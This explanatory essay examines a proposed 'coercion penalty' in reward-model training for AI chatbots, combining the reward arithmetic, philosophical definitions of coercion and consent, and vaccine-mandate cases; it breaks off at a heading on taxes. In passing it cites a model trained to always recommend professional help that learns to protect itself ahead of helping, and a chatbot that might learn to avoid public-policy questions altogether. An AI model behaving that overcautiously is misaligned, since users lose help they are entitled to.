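# Political disagreement over what counts as coercion in preference labels for AI

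## What is a coercion penalty, and how would it be trained?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly by paying people, called raters, to compare or grade a model's answers, and then adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as arguably the most common way of fitting an AI system to what people want. A preference label is a rater's recorded judgment that one answer is better than another or that an answer has some property.

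A coercion penalty is a proposed addition to this method, meant for moral and political advice. The developer would lower a model's reward whenever its answer seemed to endorse coercing people who have not consented. This requires labels for a new question, "is this coercive?", and people disagree on the answer for vaccine mandates, taxes, zoning and speech rules. Where they disagree along party lines, a developer could unintentionally tilt a model's advice towards one party. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a model with such a penalty, though all its components are standard.

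### From a question to a trained model

Suppose a town official asks a chatbot how the town should raise its childhood vaccination rate. The model drafts two answers. Draft A recommends barring unvaccinated children from the town's schools and fining parents who still refuse. Draft B recommends evening clinics, text-message reminders and home visits by nurses. Several raters each pick the better draft, and raters do the same for many thousands of pairs on other subjects.

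From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how well raters would like that answer. The usual bridge between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks draft a over draft b, and r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two drafts. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and turns zero into one half. If draft a scores 1.2 and draft b scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater picks a. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another draft's score.

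The reward model starts out with more or less arbitrary scores. For each label, the training program looks up the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater actually made, takes the negative logarithm of it as a measure of error, and shifts the model's parameters a little to make the error smaller. With a gap of 0.8, a rater who picks draft a produces an error of 0.37 and a rater who picks draft b an error of 1.17, so the surprising label pulls harder. The pulls cancel out when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose a. A 69–31 split among raters therefore ends up as a gap of 0.8, and the scores keep no trace of who the 31 were. (What that does when the raters divide by party is a subject of its own.)

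In the last stage, the chatbot answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Developers usually add a term that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift into strange text that happens to score well. When the town official later asks a question, the raters' preferences affect the answer only through what training has made the chatbot likely to write.

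### Subtracting for coercion

With the penalty, the algorithm trains the chatbot on a different number:

R = H − λC

H is the ordinary score, called r in the previous formula. C is the predicted coerciveness of the answer, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developer sets. H and C come from separate labels. Raters choose the better draft for H, and for C they judge whether a draft endorses coercing people who have not consented. A second model learns to predict their judgments about coercion.

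H is on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a λ of 2 subtracts two points from a fully coercive answer's score. If raters would otherwise choose that answer and a non-coercive one equally often, training proceeds as if they would choose the coercive one only 12% of the time.

In the town example, with invented numbers, raters score the mandate draft 1.2 for usefulness and the clinics draft 0.4. The clinics draft gets a coercion score, C, of 0.1 because a few raters dislike nurses turning up at the door.

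| λ | C of the mandate draft | R of the mandate draft | R of the clinics draft | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | mandate |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | mandate |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | clinics |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | mandate |

The last two rows differ only in how coercive the raters thought a school mandate was, and the chatbot learns opposite advice from them.

A C of 0.7 might mean that seven in ten raters would call the answer coercive, or that the typical rater finds it fairly coercive, and a developer has to pick one meaning before collecting labels. H may also contain some of the penalty already, because a rater who dislikes mandates will tend to mark the mandate draft down once as the worse answer and again as coercive. The penalty is meant for answers that endorse coercion. An answer that lists a mandate among the town's options, with the evidence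 on how well mandates work, arguably endorses nothing, but a model that has learned C from examples may still give it a high score because of its topic. The model may also base its score on tone, in which case the chatbot could lower its C by writing "school-entry requirement" instead of "force" without changing the advice.

### The case for a penalty, and the obvious reply

A developer can check a chatbot's arithmetic or run its code, but has no comparable way to check whether a town ought to fine parents. Training on moral questions therefore relies on what raters approve of, and approval changes from one generation to the next. Tomašev and two colleagues built a mathematical model of people whose values shift over time while their personal AI assistants rely on an older picture of those values. Assistants that pulled people strongly and steadily towards the older picture could keep them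 from adapting to new conditions, which the researchers call value lock-in. Their work simulates assistants and users, not raters, but the same worry applies to preference labels, because a reward model trained on this year's labels will keep rewarding this year's moral views.

Force against people who haven't consented is a decent candidate for a warning sign that holds across periods. Forced religious conversion, the removal of Indigenous children to boarding schools, and eugenics all had sincere and educated defenders. In 1927 the US Supreme Court, in *Buck v. Bell*, upheld Virginia's plan to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck against her will; in 2002 the state's governor apologised for the whole programme. A chatbot trained by 1927 raters who approved of sterilisation would presumably have recommended it. The hope behind the penalty is that many of those same raters, asked only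 whether the operation was coercive, would have said yes. If people can recognise force even when they approve of its purpose, a coercion label would carry information that an approval label lacks. Whether they can is an empirical question, and most of the case for the penalty depends on the answer.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the idea some support. It generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, but allows that rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. An advocate of the penalty can argue from history that both conditions hold when people are forced to do something for their own good or for everyone else's.

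One objection is that good causes have used force too. The Royal Navy began seizing slave ships off West Africa in 1808, and the United States freed the last of its slaves in 1865 over the objections of slaveholders. Health authorities have quarantined the sick and required vaccination. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover compulsory sterilisation. Many people now accept compulsory vaccination and are appalled by compulsory sterilisation, but a score for coerciveness alone does little to distinguish the two.

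Defenders of the penalty have two replies, and neither quite works. The first is that λ makes coercion count against an answer without ruling it out, so an answer with a high enough H can still come out ahead. But H is rater approval, so approval would decide the very cases where the penalty was supposed to correct it. The second reply is that slavery was itself coercion on an enormous scale, so abolition reduced the total. That is surely right about slavery, but it requires C to compare a proposal with what would happen without it, and a rater who looks only at the force in an answer has not made that comparison. Supporters of a vaccine mandate can also use this argument, since an infected classmate imposes a risk on a child who never agreed to it.

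Another objection is that a coercion penalty can work against democratic decisions. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) hold that an assistant should follow principles suited to its domain. They understand these principles, which include laws, as the outcome of fair deliberation across society. Most laws carry penalties, so if raters mark every fine as coercive, the developer trains the chatbot to disfavor the results of such deliberation, including an ordinance that the town passed after months of public hearings. The historical argument seems to justify a modest λ, as a reason for the chatbot to hesitate over force and look for alternatives, but it does not justify treating C as a measure of wrongness.

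### Labels, written principles and filters

So far, human raters have supplied C. A developer could get the same judgment in two other ways, each of which changes who judges and what an outsider can find out about the judgment.

The developer can write a principle, such as "prefer the answer that does not recommend coercing people who have not consented", and have another AI model apply it to pairs of drafts in place of human raters. This is cheap and fairly consistent, and the developer can publish the principle. But the principle doesn't specify whether a school-entry rule counts as coercion. The grader decides that using patterns it learned from text people wrote and labels earlier raters gave. If it returns the same verdict every time, the developer can't see from its labels that people might disagree, whereas human labels could show, for example, that seven raters in ten said yes, and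 the developer could then find out who the other three were.

A filter leaves the reward unchanged and acts after training. A classifier checks each finished answer and blocks it or sends it back for rewriting if its coercion score, C, exceeds a cut-off such as 0.6. This is crude, because an answer scoring 0.61 is blocked or rewritten while one scoring 0.59 goes through unchanged. But a filter is easier to notice than a penalty, and the developer can change the cut-off the same afternoon. A town official who asks about mandates and gets a refusal can see that the answer was blocked and complain. If the chatbot was instead trained with a penalised reward, the official gets a pleasant answer about evening clinics, with no sign that the penalty shaped it.

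### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

No developer has publicly described training a model on a coercion penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long accounts of how they want their models to behave, but these describe aims and priorities, not reward formulas, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that no such penalty is used in training. The passages most relevant to the town's question are about autonomy and agency.

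Anthropic gives its constitution a crucial role in training. In it, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within the user's own life and purview. That protects the official who is typing, but the parents who would pay the fine are third parties. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to third parties' interests, which is a looser demand than a fixed deduction for every coercive proposal. They also give a reason to be wary of a narrow penalty. In their experience, training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, learns to put protecting itself ahead of helping. Similarly, a chatbot that loses reward each time it recommends a mandate might learn either to be careful with force or to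 avoid public policy.

OpenAI comes closer to addressing coercion in its red lines, the commitments it applies to all uses of its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out helping with forced labour or persecution, and using the models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares that version with the one OpenAI issued on 29 October 2026 and finds the red lines unchanged. Hardly anyone disputes that forced labour is coercive, but an opponent of vaccine mandates could say in good faith that draft a fits the phrase "undermining human autonomy", and a supporter could disagree in equally good faith.

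The new version rests on five values, one of which is human agency, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the town, this value applies both to the official, who wants help making a choice, and to the parents, whose choice the official may be about to take away. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new text addresses the danger that a model overrides its user by privately deciding what the person "really" wants, and so slides into paternalism. A coercion penalty instead targets a model that helps its user override somebody else.

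Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, the examples fall short where guidance is most needed for a coercion penalty. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Constantin reports that the company is testing new training methods to teach the five values. It is unclear whether any of those methods assigns a numerical value to coercion.

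A developer who wanted such a number would have to get it from people, who disagree about what "coercion" means. In the town example, with λ at 2, the chatbot learns to recommend the mandate if C is below 0.5 and the clinics if C is above 0.5. Suppose most raters in one party call a school mandate coercive and most in the other do not. Then whether C is above or below 0.5 depends on how many raters from each party the developer happened to recruit, and the official who reads the chatbot's advice has no way of knowing this.

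## What does it mean to coerce someone?

A rater who judges whether a school mandate is coercive needs some definition of coercion, and often hasn't been given one. Philosophers have proposed several. They agree that a robber who points a gun at a passer-by and demands her wallet is coercing her, but they disagree about why. The robber threatens force, leaves her no decent choice and violates her rights. Because the robbery has all three features, it can't show which of them matters. Other cases have only some of them. A police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon threatens force without violating the gunman's rights, and a starving man who accepts a miserable wage has no decent choice even if nobody has threatened him.

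### Force and the threat of force

The older view ties coercion to violence and to the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, whose author, Scott Anderson, has his own position in the dispute, Thomas Aquinas identified the law's coercive power with a ruler's ability to use force on subjects, and Hobbes, Locke and Kant thought along similar lines. In 1966 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas defined coercion in these terms. He said a man is subject to force when something happens to him that he cannot prevent despite all his efforts, or when someone stops him from doing what he could otherwise have done by himself. Others coerce him when they use force against him or when the threat of it determines what he does. Lucas took imprisonment as the paradigm because a cell holds even the most "bloody-minded" prisoner.

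Anderson (2010) argues in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that a coercer creates or exploits a large difference in power and uses it to limit what another person can do, either directly, as with handcuffs, or by threatening to do so. He contrasts this with the approach that has dominated since 1969, which looks at how much pressure a threat puts on the target's choice. Philosophers who take that approach have said that a dry cleaner coerces a customer by keeping her laundry until she pays an unjust $10 surcharge. Anderson starts from police, robbers and mafiosi and counts other cases as coercion if they resemble these, so his account presumably excludes the dry cleaner. It still treats the criminal law as coercive, even when nobody can name a particular theft that the law prevented.

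This definition is attractive for labelling because a rater can look for police, penalties and locked doors without knowing what the target feels or deserves. But it leaves out social pressure. In 1859 John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", and he thought stigma could be as effective as law, since a man might as well be in prison as shut out of every way of earning a living. A rater who agrees with Mill could mark an answer as coercive for recommending that a town publish the names of people who refuse to do something, but one who agrees with Lucas would not.

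### Nozick's conditions

The American philosopher Robert Nozick redirected the discussion with an essay of 1969 that concentrated on threats. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will change the locks if she reports the broken boiler to the city. In the slightly simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, Nozick's view is that the landlord coerces her into keeping quiet if, and only if:

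1. he aims to keep her from reporting the boiler;
2. he communicates something to her;
3. his message is that, if she reports it, he will bring about a consequence that makes reporting less desirable to her than keeping quiet;
4. she finds this credible;
5. she does not report it;
6. part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

If the tenant keeps quiet only because she hates to upset people, condition 6 fails and the landlord has not coerced her. The university handout *Coercion* (2026), which rebuilds Nozick's list step by step, gives his example of a listener who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This gives the speaker a reason to stop talking, but carrying on would leave the speaker no worse off, so Nozick adds a requirement that defiance would make the person worse off. He also separates threats from warnings. An employer who would rather stay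 open, but commits to closing if workers elect a union in order to frighten them out of it, makes a threat. An employer who would close in that case anyway, and says so purely to inform the workers, gives a warning. The case is harder to classify when the employer would close anyway but announces it in the hope of swaying the vote.

Nozick's list leaves out direct force, because someone who is dragged away makes no choice. Surgeons who simply operated on Carrie Buck against her will would not have coerced her in his sense, although on Lucas's definition this would be a very clear case of coercion. The list also requires success, so if the tenant reports the boiler anyway, the landlord has only tried to coerce her. That requirement fits badly with labels for advice, since a chatbot's answer usually describes a measure that nobody has yet taken or obeyed. Some philosophers use "coercion" only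 for threats that work and "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt, and a coercion score has to measure the second.

### Why a threat needs a baseline

The landlord's threat has the same form as an offer. He promises one thing if the tenant cooperates and another if she refuses, just as a salesman tells a customer that he will provide a holiday if she pays and won't if she doesn't. Even "your money or your life" could come from a drug company selling a cure. The usual test is that a threat, unlike an offer, would make the person worse off than in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline.

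The test compares the baseline with the outcome that the person likes less. The passer-by who keeps her wallet gets shot, which does not normally happen, so the robber is making a threat. The customer who keeps her money goes without a free holiday, as people normally do, so the salesman is making an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the normal, natural or expected course of events. Those words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and he invented a case in which the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does a disagreeable task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, because it gives the slave a way to avoid a beating he would otherwise get. But it is a threat when compared with what ought to happen, because nobody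 should be beating or owning him. Most people feel that a slave who does the task acts under coercion, so what usually happens cannot be the right baseline for every case.

Nozick thinks that what ought to happen can't settle the baseline on its own either. In one of his examples, a drug dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now demands that he also carry out an unpleasant job. Morally, the dealer shouldn't be selling him drugs at all, so a refusal to sell leaves the addict no worse off than he should be. Nozick still considers the demand a threat. When what usually happens differs from what ought to happen, he uses whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. For the addict that is the usual sale, and for the slave it is the morally required treatment, in which he isn't beaten.

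Not everyone accepts the verdict on the dealer. The handout compares him to a shop that raises the price of bread, which makes its offer worse without turning it into a threat. Zimmerman (1981) notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about sellers in general. Setting the baseline at whatever people have come to expect also creates a problem, because expectations change over time. A fine that a town introduced last month makes residents worse off, but after thirty years the same fine is part of normal life and no longer counts as making them worse off.

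### Rights, preferences and coercive offers

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defence of a baseline set by what ought to happen. Under Wertheimer's two tests, a coercive proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the rights test with an employer. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive, while "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not, although the worker could lose the same job in both cases. The test of reasonable choice is also partly moral. A man who kills someone because a bully would otherwise trample his flowers can't plead that he had no choice.

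Wertheimer drew his account of coercion from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. Courts in such cases must decide whether to hold people to what they signed or did, and a definition of coercion that requires wrongdoing suits that task. It may not suit raters, who don't make such decisions.

Michael Gorr proposed in 1986 that if a person's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should always matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can prefer almost anything. Workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and customers would like free electricity. On Gorr's account, then, an employer who fires shirkers and a utility that cuts off customers who don't pay both seem to be making coercive threats, though few people would describe either that way.

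| Proposal | Against what usually happens | Against what ought to happen | Against what the person would like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber: wallet or bullet | threat | threat | threat |
| Slave owner: task or beating | offer | threat | threat |
| Dealer: extra job or no dose | threat | offer | threat |
| Employer: do your work or lose your job | not a threat | not a threat | threat |

David Zimmerman tries to explain the slave case without appealing to rights. He keeps the usual course of events as the baseline and concedes that the owner is making an offer, but argues that offers can coerce too. On his account, an offer is coercive when the person receiving it would strongly prefer to have started from some other feasible situation, and the person making it actively prevents that. The owner's offer is coercive because the slave would far rather not be a slave and the owner keeps him enslaved.

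Zimmerman tests the idea on an island with two factories, both offering terrible jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, where he could have found better work, and leaves him on the beach. The next day the owner offers him a job, when his only alternative is to starve. The owner of the other factory had no part in the kidnapping but sees the man's plight and offers him the same terms. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, disagreed about such cases, arguing that a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him makes a coercive offer, even if he did nothing to cause her predicament.

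Zimmerman keeps rights out of the definition because he thinks coercion is wrong, other things being equal, because it undermines freedom. If the slave owner's proposal were coercive because he already had a duty not to beat the slave, the breach of that duty, rather than the slave's loss of freedom, would explain why the proposal was wrong. Zimmerman also makes a preliminary point that bears directly on preference labels. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued over whether wage labour is coercive, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion meant violating someone's rights, they would have to settle whether capitalism is just before they could say whether it coerces anyone, and Zimmerman suggests that by then no one would care whether it does.

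Zimmerman acknowledges a weakness in his own account. Suppose a thief takes the car you need for work and will return it only if you do him a favour. That is coercive. Now suppose that you had stolen the car from him, and he took it back before making the same proposal. The only important difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman isn't sure what to say about this second case, and suggests that we may have to give up a few intuitions to keep the theory. Anyone who feels sure that the rightful owner isn't coercing you in the second case has a reason to bring rights back into the definition of coercion.

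### The dilemma for labelling

Wertheimer's definition is moralised, meaning that whether something is coercive depends on what people have a right to. Definitions like Lucas's and Zimmerman's are non-moralised because they use only facts such as force, threats, penalties and how badly people want to avoid them. Both kinds of definition create problems for a coercion penalty.

A rater using a moralised definition of coercion needs a theory of rights before answering. An article in the libertarian Mises Daily criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for defining coercion so loosely that it covered some peaceful actions, and contrasts this with a definition based on violence against another's person or "(just) property". Two raters could accept the second definition, agree on every fact about a tax, and still give opposite labels because they disagree about whether people have a just claim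 to their pre-tax income.

The legal philosopher William Edmundson pointed out that just law enforcement is not coercive on a moralised definition. If the state is justified in punishing a thief, then punishing him does not leave him worse off than he ought to be. For a developer, this almost defeats the point of the penalty, which was to use information that approval lacks by getting raters to recognise force even when they liked its purpose. In 1927, a rater who thought Virginia was within its rights to sterilise Carrie Buck would have applied this definition correctly by answering that the operation was not coercive.

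A non-moralised definition avoids that result, but a label based on it covers far more cases. In setting out the case for such definitions, Kiener notes that a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" and an officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" both coerce. A court that jails a murderer also coerces under this definition. Raters who apply it consistently will give high scores to every answer that recommends enforcing a law, and those scores will indicate that force is present but not whether anyone should object to it.

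Raters would still have to decide how bad a threat must be. Zimmerman puts the condition in a formula:

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n

Here A is doing what the other person demands, T is the threatened consequence, u is the value of an outcome to the person facing the threat, and n is a threshold. Losing a wallet is so much better than losing a life that the robber's demand easily meets the threshold. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not meet it. Zimmerman is unsure whether the threshold is met when someone demands $199 and threatens otherwise to throw ink on a $200 white blazer, and he doubts that it can be set that precisely. A fine raises the same difficulty, because a rich family may treat it as a fee even when a poor family could not afford to risk it.

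*Coercive Interference and Moral Judgment* (2011) takes a middle position. It presents coercion as an affront to a person's dignity as well as a limit on freedom, and gives weight to how it appears to the person subjected to it. This makes a rater's task harder in another way, because a rater who reads a policy proposal is often not that person.

### Can coercion be justified?

It would help if raters could call a measure coercive without condemning it. Kant defends punishment by arguing that although coercion hinders freedom, coercion that prevents a crime stops something that would itself have hindered freedom. Hardly anyone thinks coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to manage without some, and Wertheimer himself accepts that it can be justified. Jailing someone could be an act that needs a justification even when the state has a good one.

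Edmundson finds this unconvincing in a moralised theory, and he seems to be right about the rights test as stated. Under that test, a thief who gets the sentence he deserves is as well off as he ought to be, so there is no coercion to justify. A non-moralised definition is better for anyone who wants to distinguish "coercive" from "unjustified". Anderson gives a good reason for wanting one. A government can use the same police and prisons to enforce just laws or to drive people from their homes, and can switch between these on a leader's whim, so it is useful to have a word for these tools however they are being used.

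The reward formula still needs a moral judgment after this separation, however, because the penalty lowers the score of a just measure and an unjust one equally if both involve the same force. Raters' views about justification would have to enter through the ordinary score, H, or through a separate label. The separation would still be an improvement, because a developer could see whether raters disagree about the presence of force or about whether its use is justified. But it requires raters to treat "coercive" as a description, when in everyday speech the word is mostly a reproach, and psychologists would have to test whether people can do that.

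### Whose consent, and of what kind?

The proposed penalty applies only to coercion of people who have not consented, and philosophers also disagree about consent. The simplest kind is actual consent, where the person signed the form or said yes. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. John Locke argued in 1689 that even someone travelling on a country's highways tacitly consents to obey its government while there. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not leaping into the sea.

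Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under better conditions, such as with full information. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), a paper on the ethics of AI assistance, uses such a test to decide when paternalism is justified. For example, a distracted man steps onto a downtown train, and a friend who knows that he wants to go uptown drags him off. The friend may do so because he is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, she knows what he would choose if he were paying attention, and the tug on his arm harms him less than the wrong train would. London and Heidari think that such cases are rare. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more bluntly to political arguments from hypothetical consent, saying that a hypothetical contract is not a contract.

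The reach of the penalty depends greatly on which of these kinds of consent is required. Requiring actual consent would make the penalty apply to nearly all public policy, since hardly any law has the actual consent of everyone it binds. If living in a town counts as tacit consent to its laws, the penalty would apply to almost nothing the town does. Hypothetical consent depends on what a reasonable parent or taxpayer would accept, which is roughly what the two sides in a political dispute disagree about. A vote doesn't settle whether everyone consented, since the losing side took part but voted against the policy.

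Defining coercion with the words "have not consented" is also circular, because a rater must already have some view of coercion to know whether anyone has consented. Most philosophers think that consent given at gunpoint is invalid, although Hobbes held that covenants made out of fear are valid. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralised definitions often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, and may need a moral judgment to do it. A developer who chose a non-moralised definition to keep theories of rights out of the labels could therefore bring one back by including "have not consented" in the definition.

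### Two definitions from AI ethics

Writers on AI ethics have not agreed on a definition either. Gabriel and colleagues choose non-moralised accounts of coercion, manipulation and other forms of influence, and discuss separately what makes them permissible. They follow the philosopher Allen Wood, for whom coercion means getting someone to do what he chose not to do, or what he did because he had "no acceptable alternative". This definition sets no explicit baseline, but it depends on how bad the remaining options are, so it needs a standard for "acceptable". Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that some cases between resistible and irresistible incentives are unclear, and take no side on whether these have a right answer that nobody can know or no right answer. They are thinking mainly of coercion by AI systems that might blackmail or threaten people, so they did not design the definition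 for classifying public policies.

London and Heidari's definition of coercion uses a person's situation before the threat as the baseline, comparing the freedom they had then with their options afterwards. Following Wertheimer, it adds that the coercer must have no independent right to impose the restriction, which makes the definition moralised. Yet London and Heidari also write that prisons in a just system coerce their inmates but do no wrong, because officials have a prior right to impose the restraints. These positions are hard to reconcile. If a right to restrain someone means that the restraint isn't coercion, then just prisons don't coerce. If the right only makes coercion permissible, the condition doesn't belong in the definition.

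### Is coercion an essentially contested concept?

Such persistent disagreement brings to mind what the British philosopher W. B. Gallie called, in 1956, essentially contested concepts. He argued that people who fully understand these concepts will keep disputing their proper use, and that no argument or evidence will end the dispute, though each side can offer good reasons. His examples included democracy, art and social justice. In Gallie's account, people use such a concept to judge a valued achievement, which has several parts that they can rank differently and standards that can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, both sides trace the concept to an exemplar they share, and their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

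Coercion fits part of this description. Philosophers give different weight to force, pressure, lack of alternatives and violation of rights, and they share the robber as an exemplar. But Gallie was writing about achievements that people admire, and armed robbery is not one, so it is hard to say what it would mean for competition to develop the exemplar's achievement. Philosophers also disagree on a more basic question, whether "coercion" is a term of appraisal. It is on a moralised definition, but on Anderson's it is no more an appraisal than "imprisonment" is.

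Some of the disagreement may be ordinary ambiguity. Kiener describes a view, which he traces to the legal theorist Mitchell Berman, that no single conception of coercion covers every context. A threat to break someone's window can be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but it is too minor to excuse a killing and may be too minor to cancel consent to a contract. Two people who disagree about whether the window threat is coercive may be using the word in different senses.

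A developer can resolve ambiguity by stating which sense of "coercion" is intended, and Anderson's definition would be adequate for that. But in political argument, people mostly call a policy coercive to object to it, and Gallie's description seems more accurate there. Raters who use the word that way will not see a definition based on force as a neutral clarification, because it implies an objection to laws they consider plainly just.

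## Are vaccine mandates, taxes, zoning and speech rules coercive?

Taxes, zoning ordinances, laws against certain kinds of speech and most vaccine mandates are coercive if coercion is defined in terms of force. People who don't call one of these policies coercive usually know about the penalties behind it, but they think the policy takes nothing that people had a right to keep, or that it stops people from harming others. Their opponents reject some premise behind that view, and a rater who labels a chatbot's advice has to take a side on that premise, often without noticing.

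### Vaccine mandates

The leading American case on vaccine mandates is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated. Under state law, adults who refused had to forfeit five dollars (less than $200 in today's money). Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused. Nobody proposed to vaccinate him by force. But the court that fined him also ordered, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, that he "stand committed until the fine was paid", which meant he would be jailed if he didn't pay.

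The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan did not deny that it restrained Jacobson. He wrote that everyone is subject to "manifold restraints" for the common good, and that there could be no real liberty for all if each person could do as he liked regardless of the injury to others (reprinted in Curry TB Center, *Henning Jacobson vs Massachusetts*, 2023). This is the view that mandates are coercive but justified. John Stuart Mill had provided a principle for it in 1859, when he wrote that society may compel a person only for self-protection, never merely for that person's own good (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A mandate against a contagious disease seems to pass this test.

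An opponent of mandates can accept Mill's principle and still object that a vaccine goes into the body and can't be taken out again. American courts are very reluctant to override people's choices about their bodies, even to save a life. In 1978 a Pennsylvania judge refused to order David Shimp to donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, although he called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible. If the state can't take marrow to save a dying man, it seems strange that it can require an injection to reduce a small risk to strangers. A supporter of mandates will answer that Shimp didn't cause his cousin's illness, whereas a child with measles can infect most of the unvaccinated children in a classroom.

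The two sides therefore disagree about whether staying unvaccinated is something a person does to others or just a failure to help them. Neither description fits every case. Tetanus doesn't pass from person to person, so a tetanus mandate protects only the people who get the vaccine. Mill did not apply his harm principle to children, though, so a state could still defend such a mandate as protecting a child from the parents' choice. With measles, one more unvaccinated child adds little risk in a town where nearly everyone is immune, but much more where many people aren't. The argument from harm to others could therefore justify a mandate in the second town and fail in the first.

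The kind of penalty matters too. Jacobson could have paid once and stayed unvaccinated, so for anyone with five dollars to spare the law worked much like a fee. Losing a job is a much heavier penalty, but who imposes the condition also matters. A hospital that requires its nurses to get flu shots is setting terms for its own staff, whereas a government that orders every employer to dismiss unvaccinated workers leaves them with few other places to apply. Parents have a legal duty to educate their children, so a family that loses its school place has to find a substitute and often pay for it, even though there is no fine. The exclusion also falls on a child who probably had no say.

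Maine abolished religious exemptions from its school vaccine requirements in 2019, and NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) puts support for the change at 71% in a referendum the following year. James Childs, who objects to some vaccines as a Christian, has been unable to enrol his son in eighth grade and is paying for remote lessons. On 3 December 2026 the Supreme Court denied his emergency request for an exemption, which Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted. The order was brief and unsigned, and the lawsuit continues, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026).

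Childs concedes that Maine can require vaccination. He objects that the state excuses some children on medical grounds but won't excuse his son on religious ones. A judge can rule on that objection without deciding whether the mandate is coercive, so court rulings are of limited help to a rater who has to judge coercion directly.

In Florida, people disagree about whether schools should require some vaccines at all. The state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, said in 2025 that every vaccine mandate "drips with disdain and slavery", and the headline of CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools* includes the words "Your body is a gift from God". Techdirt's *FL House GOP Roadblocks DeSantis’ Childhood Vaccine Requirements Repeal* (2026) reported in May that Republicans in the state House had blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's repeal of childhood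 vaccine requirements. The health department then proposed a narrower change that would drop the requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (a bacterium that can cause meningitis) and pneumococcal disease (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*).

The department had planned to let parents refuse vaccines on moral and ethical grounds as well as religious ones, but it removed that exemption from the proposal (Sexton, 2026, *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule*). If mandates harm people by limiting bodily choice, it is hard to see why a parent's religion should matter. A group of family doctors is challenging the proposal on procedural grounds, and the hearing is set for December 14-18 (WUSF, 2026, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*).

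### Taxes

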